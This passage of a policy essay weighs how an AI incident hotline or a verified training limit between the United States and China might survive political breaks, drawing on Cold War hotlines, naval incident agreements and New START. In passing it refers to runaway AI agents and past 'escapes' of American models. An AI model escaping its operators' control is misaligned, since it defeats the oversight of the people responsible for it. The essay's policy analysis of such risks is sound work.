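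Keeping an agreement in force is also easier than making it work. The U.S. Air Force article cites a Pentagon count of more than 180 coercive or risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft over two years that largely overlapped with the gap in the maritime talks. The gap may not have caused the intercepts, since the same anger could explain both. Anthony, Su and Saalman (2023), in *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia*, expect close tracking at sea to become more common and think it unclear how well the existing arrangements will handle it.

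### China's nuclear build-up as a parallel

Kimmel doubts that arms control with the Soviet Union is the right comparison for limits on AI. China appears to be racing towards nuclear parity instead of negotiating while it is behind, and he thinks it will treat AI the same way. The Pentagon estimates that China had more than 600 warheads in 2024 and will have over 1,000 by 2030. The United States has about 3,700.

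He is probably right about limits, and the Soviet record supports him more than he suggests. Moscow accepted the hotline in 1963, when the United States had several times as many warheads. It did not accept limits on its long-range missiles until 1972, after it had overtaken the Americans in land-based ones.

If Beijing follows the same order, it will use an incident channel now and refuse limits on AI until it is close to parity. That would count against McGuire's strategy of widening the American lead and Plan A's assumption that China would sign an agreement if it were losing. Still, the evidence is one completed case and one unfinished one. China has also not always tried to match a stronger rival. It kept a small nuclear force for decades while the superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads. But a few surviving missiles were enough to deter an attack, and nobody knows whether the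 second-best AI would protect a country from a rival with the best one.

Liu Chong of CICIR describes a disagreement between American and Chinese scholars at unofficial nuclear talks in Shanghai in March 2024. A well-known American scholar said the United States could live with Chinese retaliation by a few warheads, but not dozens or hundreds. The Chinese scholars worried that a country unwilling to accept that vulnerability might be considering a first strike. They also argued that the main purpose of arms control was to lower the risk of war, which need not mean reducing weapons. That view leaves room for hotlines and shared rules, but an American demand to stay permanently ahead in AI would probably arouse the same suspicion as the American scholar's remark.

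### Six conditions for a lasting safeguard

These cases suggest six conditions that help a safeguard to last. None of them is enough by itself.

| Condition | Case that supports it | Case that complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Value to each side even if the other cheats | Biden and Xi issued their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons four months after China suspended nuclear talks | China suspended climate talks in 2022, although it too suffers from a warming climate |
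| A narrow technical subject | The Incidents at Sea rules avoided the size and movements of the navies | The 2015 cyber promise was narrow but depended on judging intent |
| Routine use in calm periods | Operators tested the Moscow hotline every hour | The maritime talks were routine, and China cancelled them |
| Insulation from other disputes | Naval reviews continued after the invasion of Afghanistan | American and Chinese officials kept talking during the Taiwan crisis of 1995–96 |
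| A clear owner in each government | The two navies ran the Incidents at Sea Agreement themselves | Rumsfeld had authority over military contacts in 2001 and used it to cut them |
| Support across changes of leader | Every American president since Kennedy has kept the hotline | Military talks broke down and recovered between 2022 and 2024 under the same two presidents |

The first condition for protecting a channel should be that a government values contact itself more than cutting it off as a protest. Climate talks show that a government can value the goal of cooperation and still cancel the meetings, because it can keep cutting its own emissions without them. The 2024 nuclear statement required no further meetings that either government could cancel.

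The Taiwan crisis of 1995–96 is the most hopeful exception. China fired missiles into the sea near the island, and the United States sent aircraft carriers. According to the Quincy Institute, officials could still reach each other directly, and some had known each other for years, which helped them signal both firmness and restraint. They kept talking about Taiwan, a dispute that has since led Beijing to cut off contact. Good relationships may therefore make up for poor insulation from politics, though the two countries were on much better terms in the 1990s.

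### Where the incident channel is weakest

The AI incident channel does well on the first two conditions, since both governments want to hear about a runaway AI agent and the subject can stay narrow. But most of the serious escapes known so far involved American models, so the United States would probably do most of the reporting at first. American officials might tire of that unless Chinese companies' failures were also reported through the channel.

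It has barely begun to meet the conditions on ownership and routine use, and no staff had been announced as of mid-November. Bessent and He Lifeng also handle trade, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Kimmel wants disputes over export controls to stay in the economic talks and away from AI safety, which is difficult while the same two men lead both.

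Five of the eight countermeasures China announced in August 2022 targeted civilian cooperation, so they give only limited support to Karson and Koh's preference for civilian agencies. A civilian office might be somewhat safer, but a crisis over Taiwan could still disrupt its work.

An AI warning channel might survive a crisis better if the United States and China used it daily. Duty officers could exchange a short test message every day, as operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline did every hour. Stopping these messages would be a poor public protest because few people would notice, unlike cancelling a summit or an annual meeting. The two governments could also agree in writing that warnings continue even when they suspend all other talks on AI. Beijing could ignore such a clause, but that would mean refusing a warning about a danger to its own hospitals or power stations.

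The channel also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the two countries were "never going to have a problem" as long as "you and I are in charge". The next American president takes office in January 2029, and the AI dialogue lapsed the last time the presidency changed hands. A permanent staff and automatic renewal, like that of the Incidents at Sea Agreement, would make it easier for a new president to leave the channel alone than to abolish it.

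Even a channel that stayed open might not help enough. A separate War on the Rocks article on uncrewed ships and aircraft reports that confidence-building measures sometimes seemed ineffective in scenario exercises once a full-blown crisis had begun. The channel would therefore have its best chance of preventing a war in the first hours, before the crisis fully developed.

### Where a verified limit is weakest

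A verified limit on training would meet some of the conditions better than a hotline does, because inspectors would be at work every day and each government would need a permanent office to deal with them. Its main weakness is that a country that complied would fall behind if the other cheated, so it could not tolerate a long break in inspections.

The two countries suspended or sharply cut some of their official contacts in 1989, 1999, 2001, 2008, 2010, 2022 and 2024, or about once every five years. If breaks continued at random at that rate, a ten-year agreement would have only about a one in seven chance of avoiding them all. Some breaks would not stop inspections. But one that did, and lasted as long as the break in the defence policy talks, would leave the honest side unable to detect cheating for 17 months, or nearly six of the three-month periods in the repeated game. Restraint could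 survive that only if a secret lead was worth little, and in Gan's model 17 months would be more than enough for a cheating follower to catch up.

In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, because of American support for Ukraine. Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits, but American inspectors could not return to check. The United States could still count missile silos and submarines from space, but it could learn little from satellites about what the chips inside a Chinese data centre were computing.

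Changes of leadership would be a second problem. Plan A runs until about 2040, when Xi will turn 87, and the United States will hold several presidential elections before then. A treaty would be harder to abandon than a deal between two presidents, but it would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate.

Negotiators could plan for a break in inspections. Sealed monitoring devices could keep recording while inspectors were away, so that both sides could check that period later, provided nobody had tampered with the devices. The agreement could also release the honest side from its limits if inspections stopped for, say, 60 days. That would reduce the reward for using a political quarrel as cover for cheating, but a crisis over Taiwan could then restart the AI race two months later, when both governments would be least able to talk about it.
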